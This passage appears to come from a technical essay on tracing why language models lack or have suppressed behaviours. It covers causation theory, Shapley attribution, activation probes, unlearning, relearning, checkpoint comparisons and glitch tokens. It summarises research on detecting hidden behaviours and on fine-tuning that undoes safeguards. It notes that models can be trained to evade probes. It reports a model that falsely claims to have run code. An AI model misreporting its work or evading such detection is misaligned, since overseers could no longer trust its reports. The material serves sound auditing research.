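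Schaffer treats omissions as genuine causes. Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, disagrees and calls such cases "quasi-causation". The obvious objection to Schaffer is that his view makes everyone who was never asked to water the flowers a cause of their death. His contrasts partly answer this, because the context of a conversation settles which alternatives people have in mind. The gardener's napping rather than watering killed the flowers, and few conversations would raise the possibility of a monarch watering them. But the choice of alternatives then depends on the speakers, which is close to what Beebee objected to.

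Halpern and Hitchcock show how people can disagree about omissions while agreeing about what depends on what. Their example has three variables. H is 1 if the weather is hot, W is 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D is 1 if the flowers die:

D = H × (1 − W)

In fact it was hot and she did not water them, so D = 1. To test whether her not watering them was a cause, we look at the alternative in which she waters them and they survive. Halpern and Hitchcock also require this alternative to be at least as normal as what actually happened. Someone who thinks that doing nothing is always more normal than acting will therefore never count an omission as a cause, which is Beebee's verdict. If a promise makes watering at least as normal as not watering, the omission is a cause, as McGrath says. Schaffer's verdict follows if the alternative with watering is about as normal as the one with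 cool weather. If cool weather is much more normal than watering, the heat is the better cause and the omission has a lesser status, which is roughly Dowe's position.

A scheme that can reproduce every verdict does not show which one is right. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that people can give reasons for and against judgements of normality, as lawyers do in court. Some of these judgements are hard. If everyone knows the neighbour is unreliable, nobody expects her to water the flowers, yet it would be odd if a reputation for negligence protected her from blame. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that she would be no less blameworthy, but that people would assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner who chose her.

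For work on training data, the most useful part of their scheme is that it separates the equation from the ranking. Whether added code exercises would have taught the model to fill in code is a question of dependence, which a training run can test. Because the possible additions are endless, the investigator needs a norm for selecting which ones are worth testing, and should state that norm openly. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing harm done by systems of several AI agents, does this by tying the absences it considers to duties.

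A sister model is often the most convenient norm. If a model trained in almost the same way can fill in code, the candidates shrink to whatever that model had and the failing one lacked. Neither model had the unwritten exercises, so their absence cannot explain the difference. Users of Lee and colleagues' database system similarly limit the rows that could count as missing, and *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* uses contrasts to separate the absences that explain something from those that don't. But a contrast alone won't show how the sister model acquired the skill. Botterill and Lavelle, in *The Absent Relata Problem*, recommend combining contrastive explanation with investigating the processes that produced the outcome.

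### Two stages that each remove the behaviour

Suppose that a fine-tuned model refuses a certain kind of harmful request 90% of the time. Its developers then apply preference training and reinforcement learning, and it refuses only 10% of the time. To find the cause, they retrain it with each combination of the two stages:

| Stages applied after fine-tuning | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Neither | 90% |
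| Preference training only | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10% |
| Both | 10% |

Leaving out either preference training or reinforcement learning alone changes nothing, so by the formula each stage has an effect of zero, although together they removed 80 points. The loss is overdetermined. David Lewis describes the general pattern in *Causation as Influence* (2000), in which two potential causes are present and either would have been followed by the effect on its own, so the effect depends on neither.

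The NESS test from legal theory, which AUDITA also uses, handles this better. Under this test, something is a cause if it is needed to make a set of actual conditions sufficient for the effect. Preference training and reinforcement learning are each sufficient without the other, so both stages are causes. But the test does not measure how much each one contributed.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, do give amounts. The calculation starts with neither stage, adds them one at a time, and records how far each lowers the refusal rate. It then averages over the possible orders. If preference training enters first, it lowers the rate by 80 points and reinforcement learning lowers it by 0. In the opposite order the figures swap. The values are

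preference training: (80 + 0) / 2 = 40 points

reinforcement learning: (0 + 80) / 2 = 40 points

and they add up to the full loss of 80, as Shapley values always do.

For a developer who wants to know whether dropping preference training alone would bring the refusals back, the right figure is zero, because it would not. For someone deciding whether to add preference training to a model that has had neither stage, the right figure is 80. A Shapley value of 40 divides the blame but does not predict the result of any run, since none of the four models refuses 50% of the time. Meliou and colleagues' formula for databases would give each stage a responsibility of 1/2, because removing either stage makes a difference only once the other has been removed.

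The Shapley values would also be 40 and 40 if the refusals disappeared only when the model went through both stages, so that it refused 90% of the time after either one alone. Leaving out either stage would then restore 80 points, and the two effects would sum to 160, twice the actual loss. Halpern and Hitchcock's forest fire has the same two versions. In one, lightning or a match is enough to start it; in the other, the wood is so wet that it takes both. The developers would have to change both stages if either one is enough to remove the refusals, but only one if it takes both, so it is safer to report all four refusal rates than a single figure for each stage.

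When an outcome needs two causes, people tend to blame the one that broke a rule. Halpern and Hitchcock cite an experiment by Knobe and Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant both take pens from a receptionist's desk, leaving none for an important message. Only the assistants have permission to take them. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants on average rated the claim that the professor caused the problem 2.2 and the same claim about the assistant −1.2, although the problem depended equally on both. A dataset that someone used against company policy could likewise get more than its share of the blame.

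Stage effects add up only if each stage has the same effect whether or not the others took place. There is little reason to expect this, because each stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Zhang and colleagues estimate a stage's effect by adding up the effects of its steps, but the bound on the estimate's error grows with the square of the size of the changes those steps made, so the sum is guaranteed to be close only when the changes are small.

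Saved checkpoints would suggest another way to divide the 80-point drop. If preference training came first, the refusal rate fell from 90% to 10% during that stage and stayed there, so preference training would seem to account for all 80 points. The checkpoints correctly show when the refusals disappeared, but they are a poor guide to getting them back. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a murder with a similar structure. Paula poisons Victoria's tea, but Sharon shoots Victoria before the poison takes effect. Sharon's shot causes the death, but Victoria would have died from the poison without it.

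### Changes too small to see in samples

An effect can also appear to be zero because the target measure is not sensitive enough to detect it. Suppose a change of data raises the probability of an expected answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The answer is now 100 times as likely, and its log-probability has risen by 4.6, from −13.8 to −9.2. But an investigator who draws 1,000 samples before the change and 1,000 after it has about a 90% chance of never seeing the answer. Even after the change, it would take about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

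By comparison, a change that raises another answer's probability from 10% to 50% adds only 1.6 to its log-probability but produces about 400 more appearances in 1,000 samples. The two measures therefore rank these changes in opposite orders. Log-probability is better for finding causes of a very rare behaviour, but the rate in samples is closer to what users experience, and anyone who claims that the behaviour has returned needs to show it in samples. Log-probability is also less informative than the rate when probabilities are close to 1. If the probability of a refusal rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its log-probability increases by only about 0.1, while the share of requests the model fails to refuse drops from 10% to 1%.

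A measure stuck at its floor can also make two separate effects look like overdetermination. Suppose that two stages each make an answer 100 times less likely:

| Stages removed | Probability | Log-probability | Expected appearances in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | 0.001 |
| Either one | 1 in 10,000 | −9.2 | 0.1 |
| Both | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | 10 |

In the samples, removing either stage alone seems to do nothing, but removing both brings the answer back, as with the overdetermined refusals. Each removal adds 4.6 to the answer's log-probability and removing both adds 9.2, so the effects are exactly additive. An investigator who finds that no single removal changes the rate should check the log-probabilities before concluding that the causes are redundant.

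## Telling an absent ability from a suppressed one

Before looking for causes, investigators have to test whether a model never learned a behaviour or still has it in suppressed form, because the answer determines which data to search. Searching the preference pairs won't explain why a model lacks a fact that the pretraining text never supplied, and adding text about a fact may not help if the model has already learned it.

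Passing one of these tests shows that the model has the ability, provided the test did not supply the answer. Because a failure shows only that this test did not bring the ability out, it makes sense to start with the test that takes the fewest resources and move to more demanding ones while the behaviour stays missing.

### Samples and log-probabilities

The cheapest test is to ask many times. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 short stories and pieces of advice from chat models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and looked for problems that went away through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or something similar. There were none. If the true rate of such endings were p, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples would be

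(1 − p)^n

With n = 300, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.01, so the rate could still be close to 1%. Shigemura's 95% interval runs from 0 to 1.2%. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 samples, and one in a million would take about three million.

The limit also applies only to the average over all the prompts. The 300 responses covered three models, ten scenarios and two kinds of task, which leaves five responses for each combination. A single combination could produce miraculous endings 45% of the time and have a 5% chance of showing none in five attempts. Estimating the rate for a particular prompt therefore requires more samples of that prompt.

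When Shigemura asked the same models directly for examples of such solutions, they gave them in 80–87% of trials, so they clearly know what a miraculous rescue is. This doesn't show that any training stage suppressed such rescues in the stories. Shigemura attributes their absence to the training that shapes a model's replies, but the study includes no checkpoint from before that training. Stories about missed deadlines may also rarely end in miracles in the pretraining text. Listing examples is a different task from ending a story with one, and Shigemura alone classified the responses, counting doubtful cases as absent.

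Log-probability can detect an answer far too rare to sample, but it has to be compared with the log-probability of wrong answers. Suppose the expected answer has a log-probability of −12. A long or oddly worded answer could score that low in any model, so the investigator also scores wrong answers of the same kind and length. If those average −18, the right answer is about 400 times as likely as a typical wrong one, which would be hard to explain if the model had no information about the fact. If they also average −12, the test gives no evidence that the model knows the fact. If they average −7, the right answer is less likely than arbitrary wrong ones, which suggests that something in training lowered its probability.

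Common names score well after almost any question, so it helps to check that the right answer scores higher after this question than after others. A low score still doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, as Gemma 2's answers about the Volvo B58 showed.

### Changed prompts and supplied openings

Changing the prompt is sometimes enough to show suppression, as with OLMo 2's refusals. For facts, Calderon and colleagues prompt the model with the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing name. These passages average about 116 words and do not contain the name, so a model that completes one correctly has probably stored the fact.

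They switch off step-by-step reasoning for this test, because a model can sometimes work out a fact that it never stored. They ask ordinary questions with reasoning both on and off. Reasoning before answering let the models recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Multiple-choice questions also help models recall some facts, including those that are hard to retrieve because of the order in which the source text gives the names.

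Whether a model shows what it knows can depend on how a question is framed. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, gave Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, false claims about 25 facts. When they presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, the model went along with it for 18 of the 25 facts. When they stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for one to four facts, depending on the framing. An investigator who used only the first kind of prompt might have concluded that the model did not know most of these facts.

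Another approach is to write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue. This can get past a habit of starting every reply in the same way, but it can also lead a model into saying things it had no tendency to say. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested this approach on five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a behaviour, such as failing to mention an obvious danger, that appeared only in narrow circumstances, and the other did not. They tried five supplied openings and five prompts that cast the model as a character other than an assistant, and collected 100 responses from each model to each prompt. The behaviour appeared about equally often in both members of a pair, so an investigator could not tell from these responses which model had it. Without the second model for comparison,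 an investigator could have mistaken any appearance of the behaviour for a discovery.

### Reading the activations

As a model turns a prompt into a reply, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which can contain information that the reply does not. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) reads these activations with a method adapted from a police technique, the Concealed Information Test. In that test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and measures which one gets the strongest physical response. Dingeto shows a model a multiple-choice question and measures which option its activations mark as correct.

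Let x(q, j) be the activations at the last token of option j in question q, taken from one layer of the model. The method starts with a set of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to do otherwise. It then calculates how the right option differs from the wrong ones on average:

w = average over these questions of [x(q, right option) − mean of x(q, wrong options)]

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. For a new question, each option gets the score

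r(j) = x(q, j) · w

which is higher the further the option's activations extend in that direction. The option with the highest score is the one that the model "recognises". In Gemma 2 9B, ten questions were enough to find a direction that worked on other questions, but only in the middle layers. Near the output, the signal almost disappeared.

Dingeto tried the method on eight models from five families that were giving wrong answers to questions they could answer. It identified the right option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions the models could not answer, its accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Adding the direction to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma 2 choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This shows that the direction can influence the model's choices, but not that those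 choices normally depend on it.

The result changed after unlearning, which is training intended to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. In Gemma 2, recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never known. When Dingeto removed only cybersecurity knowledge, recognition in that subject fell to 0.34, while biology dropped from 0.91 to 0.68 and chemistry from 0.76 to 0.51. Unlearning therefore affected the other subjects too, but knowledge of them could still be detected. Only a single run supports this selectivity. In zephyr-7b-beta, two unlearning methods left biology recognition at 0.46 and 0.51, so some of the signal survived.

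A high score is good evidence that a missing answer is suppressed. Without an earlier checkpoint, a low score doesn't show whether the knowledge was erased or the model never had it. Training a model to evade the method can also lower recognition to the level seen on questions whose answers the model doesn't know. The method needs a list of candidate answers, so it suits facts better than open-ended reasoning.

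A model's activations may also contain information that plays no part in its answer. Davide and Collovà trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to detect truth in Minerva-7B. The probe was right 77% of the time, but removing the direction it relied on restored none of the correct answers. They then looked at 25 cases in which the model repeated a falsehood although its activations contained traces of the true answer. Removing the direction associated with the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of them. These 11 successes are more informative than the failure of the first removal, since erasing a signal of truth isn't an obvious way to recover a true answer. Still, the contrast is a reason to test whether changing the activations changes the answer before blaming a failure on information that a probe has found.

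### Ignorance by construction

Dingeto's "unknown" questions are ones that the model failed to answer reliably, which is a weak label in a test of whether failure means ignorance. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions about authors invented for a benchmark called TOFU. A model could know about these authors only if its training data included the benchmark. That is possible for newer models, because TOFU has been public since 2024, but all ten models in the study scored 0% on the questions.

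For each question, Peleg and colleagues subtract the activations for an anonymous version from those for the original:

Δv = h(question with the name) − h(same question without the name)

Here h is the average activation over the question's tokens. The subtraction cancels much of what the two versions have in common, such as grammar, and leaves what the name contributes. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. One measure of scatter uses the squared distances between the average directions of ten batches of questions, where 0 means the averages all agree and 2 means they are unrelated. The scatter was greater for the invented authors than for Harry Potter in all ten models, by about 1.2 on average.

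They then applied several unlearning methods to three models. After one method, the answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had no overlap with the correct ones, yet the scatter had barely changed from the original. The answers alone suggested that the model's knowledge of the subject was gone, but the structure associated with that knowledge remained.

That structure does not consistently predict whether the knowledge can be recovered. Greater scatter correlated with less recovery when Peleg and colleagues put examples in the prompt (−0.51), but a related measure of scatter correlated with more recovery when they altered the activations directly (+0.48). Harry Potter is also among the best-known subjects in any training set. A model that only partly knows a subject, such as a minor novelist, could fall anywhere between the two extremes, and the study did not test such cases.

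### When "I can't answer" is the default

A model's own statement that it cannot answer is weaker evidence than any of these readouts. In 2025, interpretability researchers found one reason in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features are patterns of activation that stand for recognisable concepts. In this model, features for the assistant's role switch on a "can't answer" response by default, and features for familiar names switch it off. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the default stays on when a name is unfamiliar.

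A model may decline to give a fact that it has stored if the name is too obscure to switch off its default refusal. It may also invent an answer if the name is familiar but the fact is missing, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did when asked to name a paper by an author it recognised.

In related experiments on other models, changing such features made a chat model refuse questions about well-known subjects or make up details about unknown ones. The features had been found in the model before chat training, which suggests that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. Someone investigating an "I don't know" should therefore consider the stage that taught the model when to decline, as well as the training text about the subject.

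### How quickly the behaviour comes back

In the most resource-intensive test, the investigator fine-tunes the model on a small amount of data and measures how quickly the behaviour appears. This assumes that a model recovers a suppressed ability faster than it learns a new one. The data must not contain the answers being tested, or the model may learn them from it.

The relearning test can contradict the other tests. After unlearning, Dingeto's readout fell to the level of unknown questions, but Dingeto also cites several papers in which light fine-tuning or small edits to the parameters recovered much of what unlearning had removed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite similar work and report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased when no prompt or trigger can bring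 it back without a change to the parameters. By that criterion the unlearned models have lost the knowledge, but by the relearning test much of it was only suppressed. Anyone who claims that a model has lost something should therefore state which test it failed.

Fine-tuning can also improve the scores of models that were hiding nothing. The speed of learning therefore means little without a comparison, and Kane and colleagues build one into their method. They add a small set of trainable parameters to the model but update only a random fraction of them, which makes learning harder, and compare the result with updating all of them:

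recovered share = behaviour score with a fraction p / behaviour score with all

The fraction must be large enough that some models learn the behaviour but small enough that not all of them do, because otherwise there is no difference between the models.

Kane and colleagues applied this to Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. A large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that cause these false claims, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When they trained 5% of the added parameters on examples of each behaviour, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two.

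Qwen can surely write an angry sentence, so the zero for lashing out doesn't indicate a missing ability. Safety training has probably discouraged both of the slower behaviours, and a strongly suppressed behaviour might take as long to appear as an unfamiliar one. This method shows a model's existing inclinations better than it shows its abilities.

The method also failed in one of five controlled cases. Kane and colleagues took five models, each with a different hidden behaviour, and trained each of them on examples of all five behaviours. Four models stood out on their own behaviour, but the fifth, which tended to leave long tasks unfinished, did not. The method's rates of false alarms and missed cases are unknown, and it works only if the investigator already has examples of the suspected behaviour or something close to it.

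### Deep Ignorance, a case with a known cause

Peleg and colleagues say the ideal reference for such tests is a model trained from scratch on text that provably excludes the subject, but they considered this too expensive. O'Brien and colleagues built something close to it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with the full data and others with most of the text on one sensitive area of biology filtered out. They also suppressed the same knowledge in models that had been trained on the full data. They therefore knew why the knowledge was missing in each group: the filtered models had learned very little of the subject, while the suppressed models had learned it and then stopped showing it.

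The filter began with a list of terms characteristic of the subject. The stricter version removed every document containing two or more of them, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed from the later part of training. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the non-profit laboratory that led the work, points out that only the data differed between the models, which justifies attributing the difference in results to the filter. General ability hardly changed, although the stricter version slightly lowered the score on one broad test of knowledge.

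For the suppressed models, O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when the forbidden subject comes up. The two groups compare as follows:

| Test | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Below the unfiltered model | Lower still |
| Questions without listed options | About chance | Slightly above the filtered models |
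| Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text | No change | Knowledge quickly returns |
| Fine-tuning on papers about the subject | Improves, but stays below the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps | Soon back to the unfiltered model's level |

The suppressed models scored lower on the multiple-choice questions than the filtered models, which had barely encountered the subject. Anyone relying on that score would have confused the models that lacked the knowledge with those that were suppressing it. Some of the filtered models' advantage may have come from general strategies for guessing among options, because O'Brien and colleagues found that attacks on the activations raised these models' multiple-choice scores but not their scores on questions without options.

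Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text separates the groups most clearly. That text was not about the subject, so any ability that returned must already have been in the model. Training on relevant papers is a less direct test, because any model can learn from them. The filtered models improved, but they still trailed the unfiltered model after about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the suppressed models withstood. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms, so a determined user with enough good data could go further.

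The filtered models lacked the facts but could use them when the prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it. A correct answer to a prompt that contains the answer therefore shows that a model can use information in its prompt, and is not evidence of suppressed knowledge.

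These results come from one size of model, one subject and models without instruction training, so they may not carry over to behaviours such as refusing or being rude. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude or attempt a harmful request without precise knowledge. If so, quick relearning is good evidence that a missing fact was suppressed, but much weaker evidence that a missing tendency was, because a model might pick up a tendency quickly even if no earlier stage had taught it.

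## Finding the stage responsible

If tests suggest that a model lost a behaviour or still has it in suppressed form, the next step is to find the training stage responsible. Investigators with saved checkpoints can apply the target measure to each one, using the same prompts and scoring, to find when the behaviour disappeared. Showing that a stage caused the change requires retraining the model without that stage, or with a shorter or different version of it.

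### Comparing checkpoints

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the variety of answers from 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They took prompts from 15 tasks, ranging from maths problems to short stories, and drew 16 answers to each prompt. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the average distance between the answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks. The base model is the checkpoint from just before fine-tuning.

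| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The 38-point loss of variety attributed to the chat version's fine-tuning is misleading, because it includes the effect of the reasoning stage that the two versions share. That stage left only 38% of the base model's variety. The chat version had 62% after its own fine-tuning, so that fine-tuning added 24 points.

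Even with the right starting points, the stage during which a behaviour disappears may not be the one that caused the loss. Preference training removed 23 points of variety from the chat version and only 4 from the reasoning version. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the earlier fine-tuning, which had left the reasoning version with little variety to lose.

The choice of measure can also make a later stage look responsible. Suppose a model can either refuse a request or comply, and always gives the likelier reply. Fine-tuning lowers the probability of refusing from 90% to 55%, and preference training lowers it to 45%. The model stops refusing during preference training, although fine-tuning caused most of the decline in probability. Log-probabilities would show the earlier decline. But no measurement at the checkpoints can show whether a later stage would have removed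 the behaviour anyway, as in the overdetermined loss of refusals.

### A fair test for the base model

A base model has learned to continue documents, so it often fails tests written for assistants. After a harmful request, it may write another request or a paragraph of a novel, which is neither a refusal nor compliance. An investigator who scores this as a failure to refuse could wrongly conclude that the model learned everything about refusing during fine-tuning.

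On the GSM8K maths problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt, and the finished reasoning version 93%. But when Karouzos and colleagues allowed 16 attempts, every model they tested, including the base model, solved 94–97% of the problems at least once. The answers are numbers, so lucky guesses probably explain little of this. The base model could already solve most of the problems, and later training made it more reliable.

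A fairer test presents the question in a document where an answer would naturally follow, such as a list of solved problems or an interview transcript. Trying several layouts helps, as does comparing the log-probabilities of possible replies in addition to sampling them. The examples in the document should not display the behaviour under test, because after a transcript with two refusals, a base model may write a third simply by continuing the pattern.

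Sampling settings also affect how varied a model's answers are. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended value for the base model is 1.0. A lower temperature makes the sampler pick less likely tokens less often. Using the same temperature for every model keeps the comparison controlled, but it probably understates how varied the base model's answers would be in normal use.

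Mistakes can inflate a base model's measured variety, because sixteen different wrong answers count as variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On a test of exact instruction-following, 83% of the loss in variety remained. On two sets of programming problems, 38% and less than 10% remained, so most of the variety that later training removed there was among wrong answers.

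### Training without the stage

Some versions of Olmo 3 skipped fine-tuning and preference training and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the base model's variety, which points to the two skipped stages together as the cause of the lost variety but doesn't show which one was responsible. These versions were also much weaker, scoring 50–61% on GSM8K against 80% for the finished chat version. When another model compared their stories with the base model's, each side won about half the time. Reinforcement learning had no reward for storytelling and may have hardly changed how the model writes stories, in which case their variety would have survived anyway.

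Shortening a stage shows how much training the change requires. If a behaviour disappears in the first tenth of a stage, leaving out the second half will not bring it back. Replacing only the data or only the objective can show which of the two was responsible.

In June 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published an informal comparison of this kind for two large commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team took the pretrained versions, gave them only supervised fine-tuning on Gemini's usual mixture of data, and compared them with the production models, which had also been through the later stages. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless and harmful requests, and cheating on a programming task. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts and used a program to look for unwanted behaviour. Contrary to the team's expectations,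 the fine-tuned models gave very similar results to the production models. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour comes from pretraining and fine-tuning combined, but warned that other model families, or future versions of Gemini, might differ.

Commenters objected that the comparison does not separate pretraining from fine-tuning. Separating them would require testing the pretrained models before any fine-tuning, with the kind of fair test described above. If a Gemini model fails to refuse something, the comparison is a reason to check the fine-tuning data before checking the reinforcement learning, but the cause could still be in pretraining.

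Another commenter suggested that Gemini's safety training by reinforcement learning might be weak, in which case removing it would change little. The tests may also have missed whatever it did change. A third commenter asked what counted as fine-tuning, and in particular whether it included imitating replies that another model had written under special instructions. If so, reinforcement learning could have shaped the model that wrote those replies, and the fine-tuned model could have picked up the effects of that training by imitation.

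### Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

Retraining a large model without one of its stages takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the result from a record of the original run. A stage's effect is the target measure m for the actual model minus m for the model that skipped the stage. The first value is easy to compute. To estimate the second, they calculate how far each step of the stage moved the parameters and follow the effect of that change through the rest of training.

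Let d be the difference that one step made. Leaving aside two refinements that the full method includes (momentum and weight decay), each later step k changes it to

d_new = (I − η_k H_k) d

Here I is the identity matrix, η_k is the learning rate, and H_k describes how the gradient at that step changes with the parameters. At the end of training, the estimated effect of the step is the gradient of m multiplied by the remaining difference. Adding up these estimates for every step in the stage gives the estimated effect of the stage.

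Suppose a model has a single parameter, one step raised it by 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and H is 2. Each later step multiplies the difference by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so after ten steps only 0.054 is left. If the expected answer's log-probability falls by 3 for every unit the parameter rises, the step's estimated effect is −0.16. H can also be negative. If it is −2, each step multiplies the difference by 1.2, and after ten steps it has grown to 3.1. The method is a first-order approximation, which treats every relationship as a straight line, so it becomes less accurate as the difference grows.

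Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

error ≤ ½ L D² e^(2ηΛn)

D is the total size of the changes the stage made, and L reflects how sharply the quantities involved curve. The exponent contains the highest learning rate η, a constant Λ for how strongly training can amplify a difference, and n, the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. If ηΛ is 0.001, the exponential factor is about 7 when n is 1,000 and about 485 million when n is 10,000. The true error may be far smaller, but the guarantee is useless for an early stage of a long run. The method therefore suits late stages best, where it could help explain why a model stopped refusing a request, and suits gaps that arose early in pretraining least.

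In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues deliberately created a missing behaviour by training a small network on handwritten digits with every 4 removed, except for a single 4 inserted at one step. The method estimated that this step greatly increased the log-probability the network gave to "4" for the inserted digit and others like it. This is a useful check on the method because the step responsible was known in advance, although the increase does not mean that one example made the network good at recognising 4s.

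They also retrained models with whole stages skipped and compared the actual effects on a sample of test items with the estimates. For the handwritten digits, the average correlation was about 0.95. The larger tasks gave these correlations:

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde hair in photos of celebrities | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity in public comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
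| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

In the first two tasks, the earliest stage has the lowest correlation, as the error limit would suggest, but for the X-rays the last stage has the lowest. A high correlation is also little evidence that the estimates are the right size. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be perfect.

The estimates can still help to choose which stages to skip. In the celebrity photos, hair colour is associated with gender, so a network can learn to use one as a clue to the other. Zhang and colleagues divided training into ten parts and retrained without the two that had most increased the network's use of this misleading clue. The network's log-probability for the clue fell by 0.11. When they instead skipped the part that had most reduced its use, the log-probability rose by 0.09.

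All these models are small by current standards; the largest task in the table used a fine-tuned Gemma 3. The method assumes stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer than developers normally use for large language models. It also needs the gradients, settings and optimizer states from the whole run, which few developers publish. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the full calculation would involve matrices with 14 billion rows and columns. Working layer by layer reduces the computation but ignores interactions between layers. Zhang and colleagues regard the method's use on large models as an open question.

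The method is less informative when the responsible data is spread thinly. When Zhang and colleagues scattered sabotaged images evenly through training, the method was worse at picking out the affected batches than when the images were concentrated in a few. Preference pairs that discourage refusals could be spread through a whole stage in the same way.

### Tokens that a model never learned

Some language models cannot reliably repeat certain strings, even though each is a single token in their vocabulary. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces such failures to a mismatch between the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. Developers usually build a tokenizer from a separate sample of text by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces that often occur together. If a string is common in that sample but almost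 absent from the model's training text, the string gets a token that the model never learns to use.

The failure can be detected in the model's parameters. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. In most designs, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears, apart from gradually shrinking all embeddings towards zero. Land and Bartolo therefore look for embeddings that are very small or similar to those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompt the model to repeat each candidate token, and confirm the failure if the token's probability stays below 1%. For OLMo v1.7, whose developers supplied token counts, the embeddings closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training.

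Some models share a tokenizer but not their training text, which gives a natural comparison:

| Model | Tokenizer | Failures among tested tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | From GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built from its training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | From GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

Both tokenizers left many more tokens unlearned in the models that borrowed them than in the original models. For example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed failure in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Since the same tokenizer works well with one body of text and badly with another, the cause is the combination of tokenizer and training text. Some other differences between models also matter, since Gemma 2B had about four times as many confirmed failures as Gemma 7B with the same tokenizer.

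To find this cause, the investigator has to compare the tokenizer's training text with the model's. Comparing checkpoints would not help, because the behaviour is missing from all of them. For StarCoder2, a code model whose developers published the tokenizer's data, Land and Bartolo traced several unlearned tokens to a single document, which illustrated the maximum length of a Java variable name by repeating a long string of mock Latin.

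The later *MUTANT* (2025) tests the tokenizer's effect more directly by comparing two tokenizers that share the first 90% of their vocabulary and were built from the same text. One fills the remaining 10% with more pieces of words, and the other with multi-word phrases. Models trained with the phrases had far fewer tokens whose embeddings resembled those of unused tokens. Because only part of the tokenizer changed, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between unrelated models. But the count relies on embeddings alone, which Land and Bartolo found to be an imperfect guide to behaviour.

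*GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes repairing such tokens without changing the model's parameters, by splitting the affected text into different tokens. This can work only if the model already handles the same string when it is spelled with other tokens, so where the repair works, the model has learned the word but not the token. An embedding can also be odd because pretraining contained too much of a token rather than too little. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes clusters of objectionable vocabulary in Qwen2.5-1.5B that probably stand out for this reason.

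### Where variety goes

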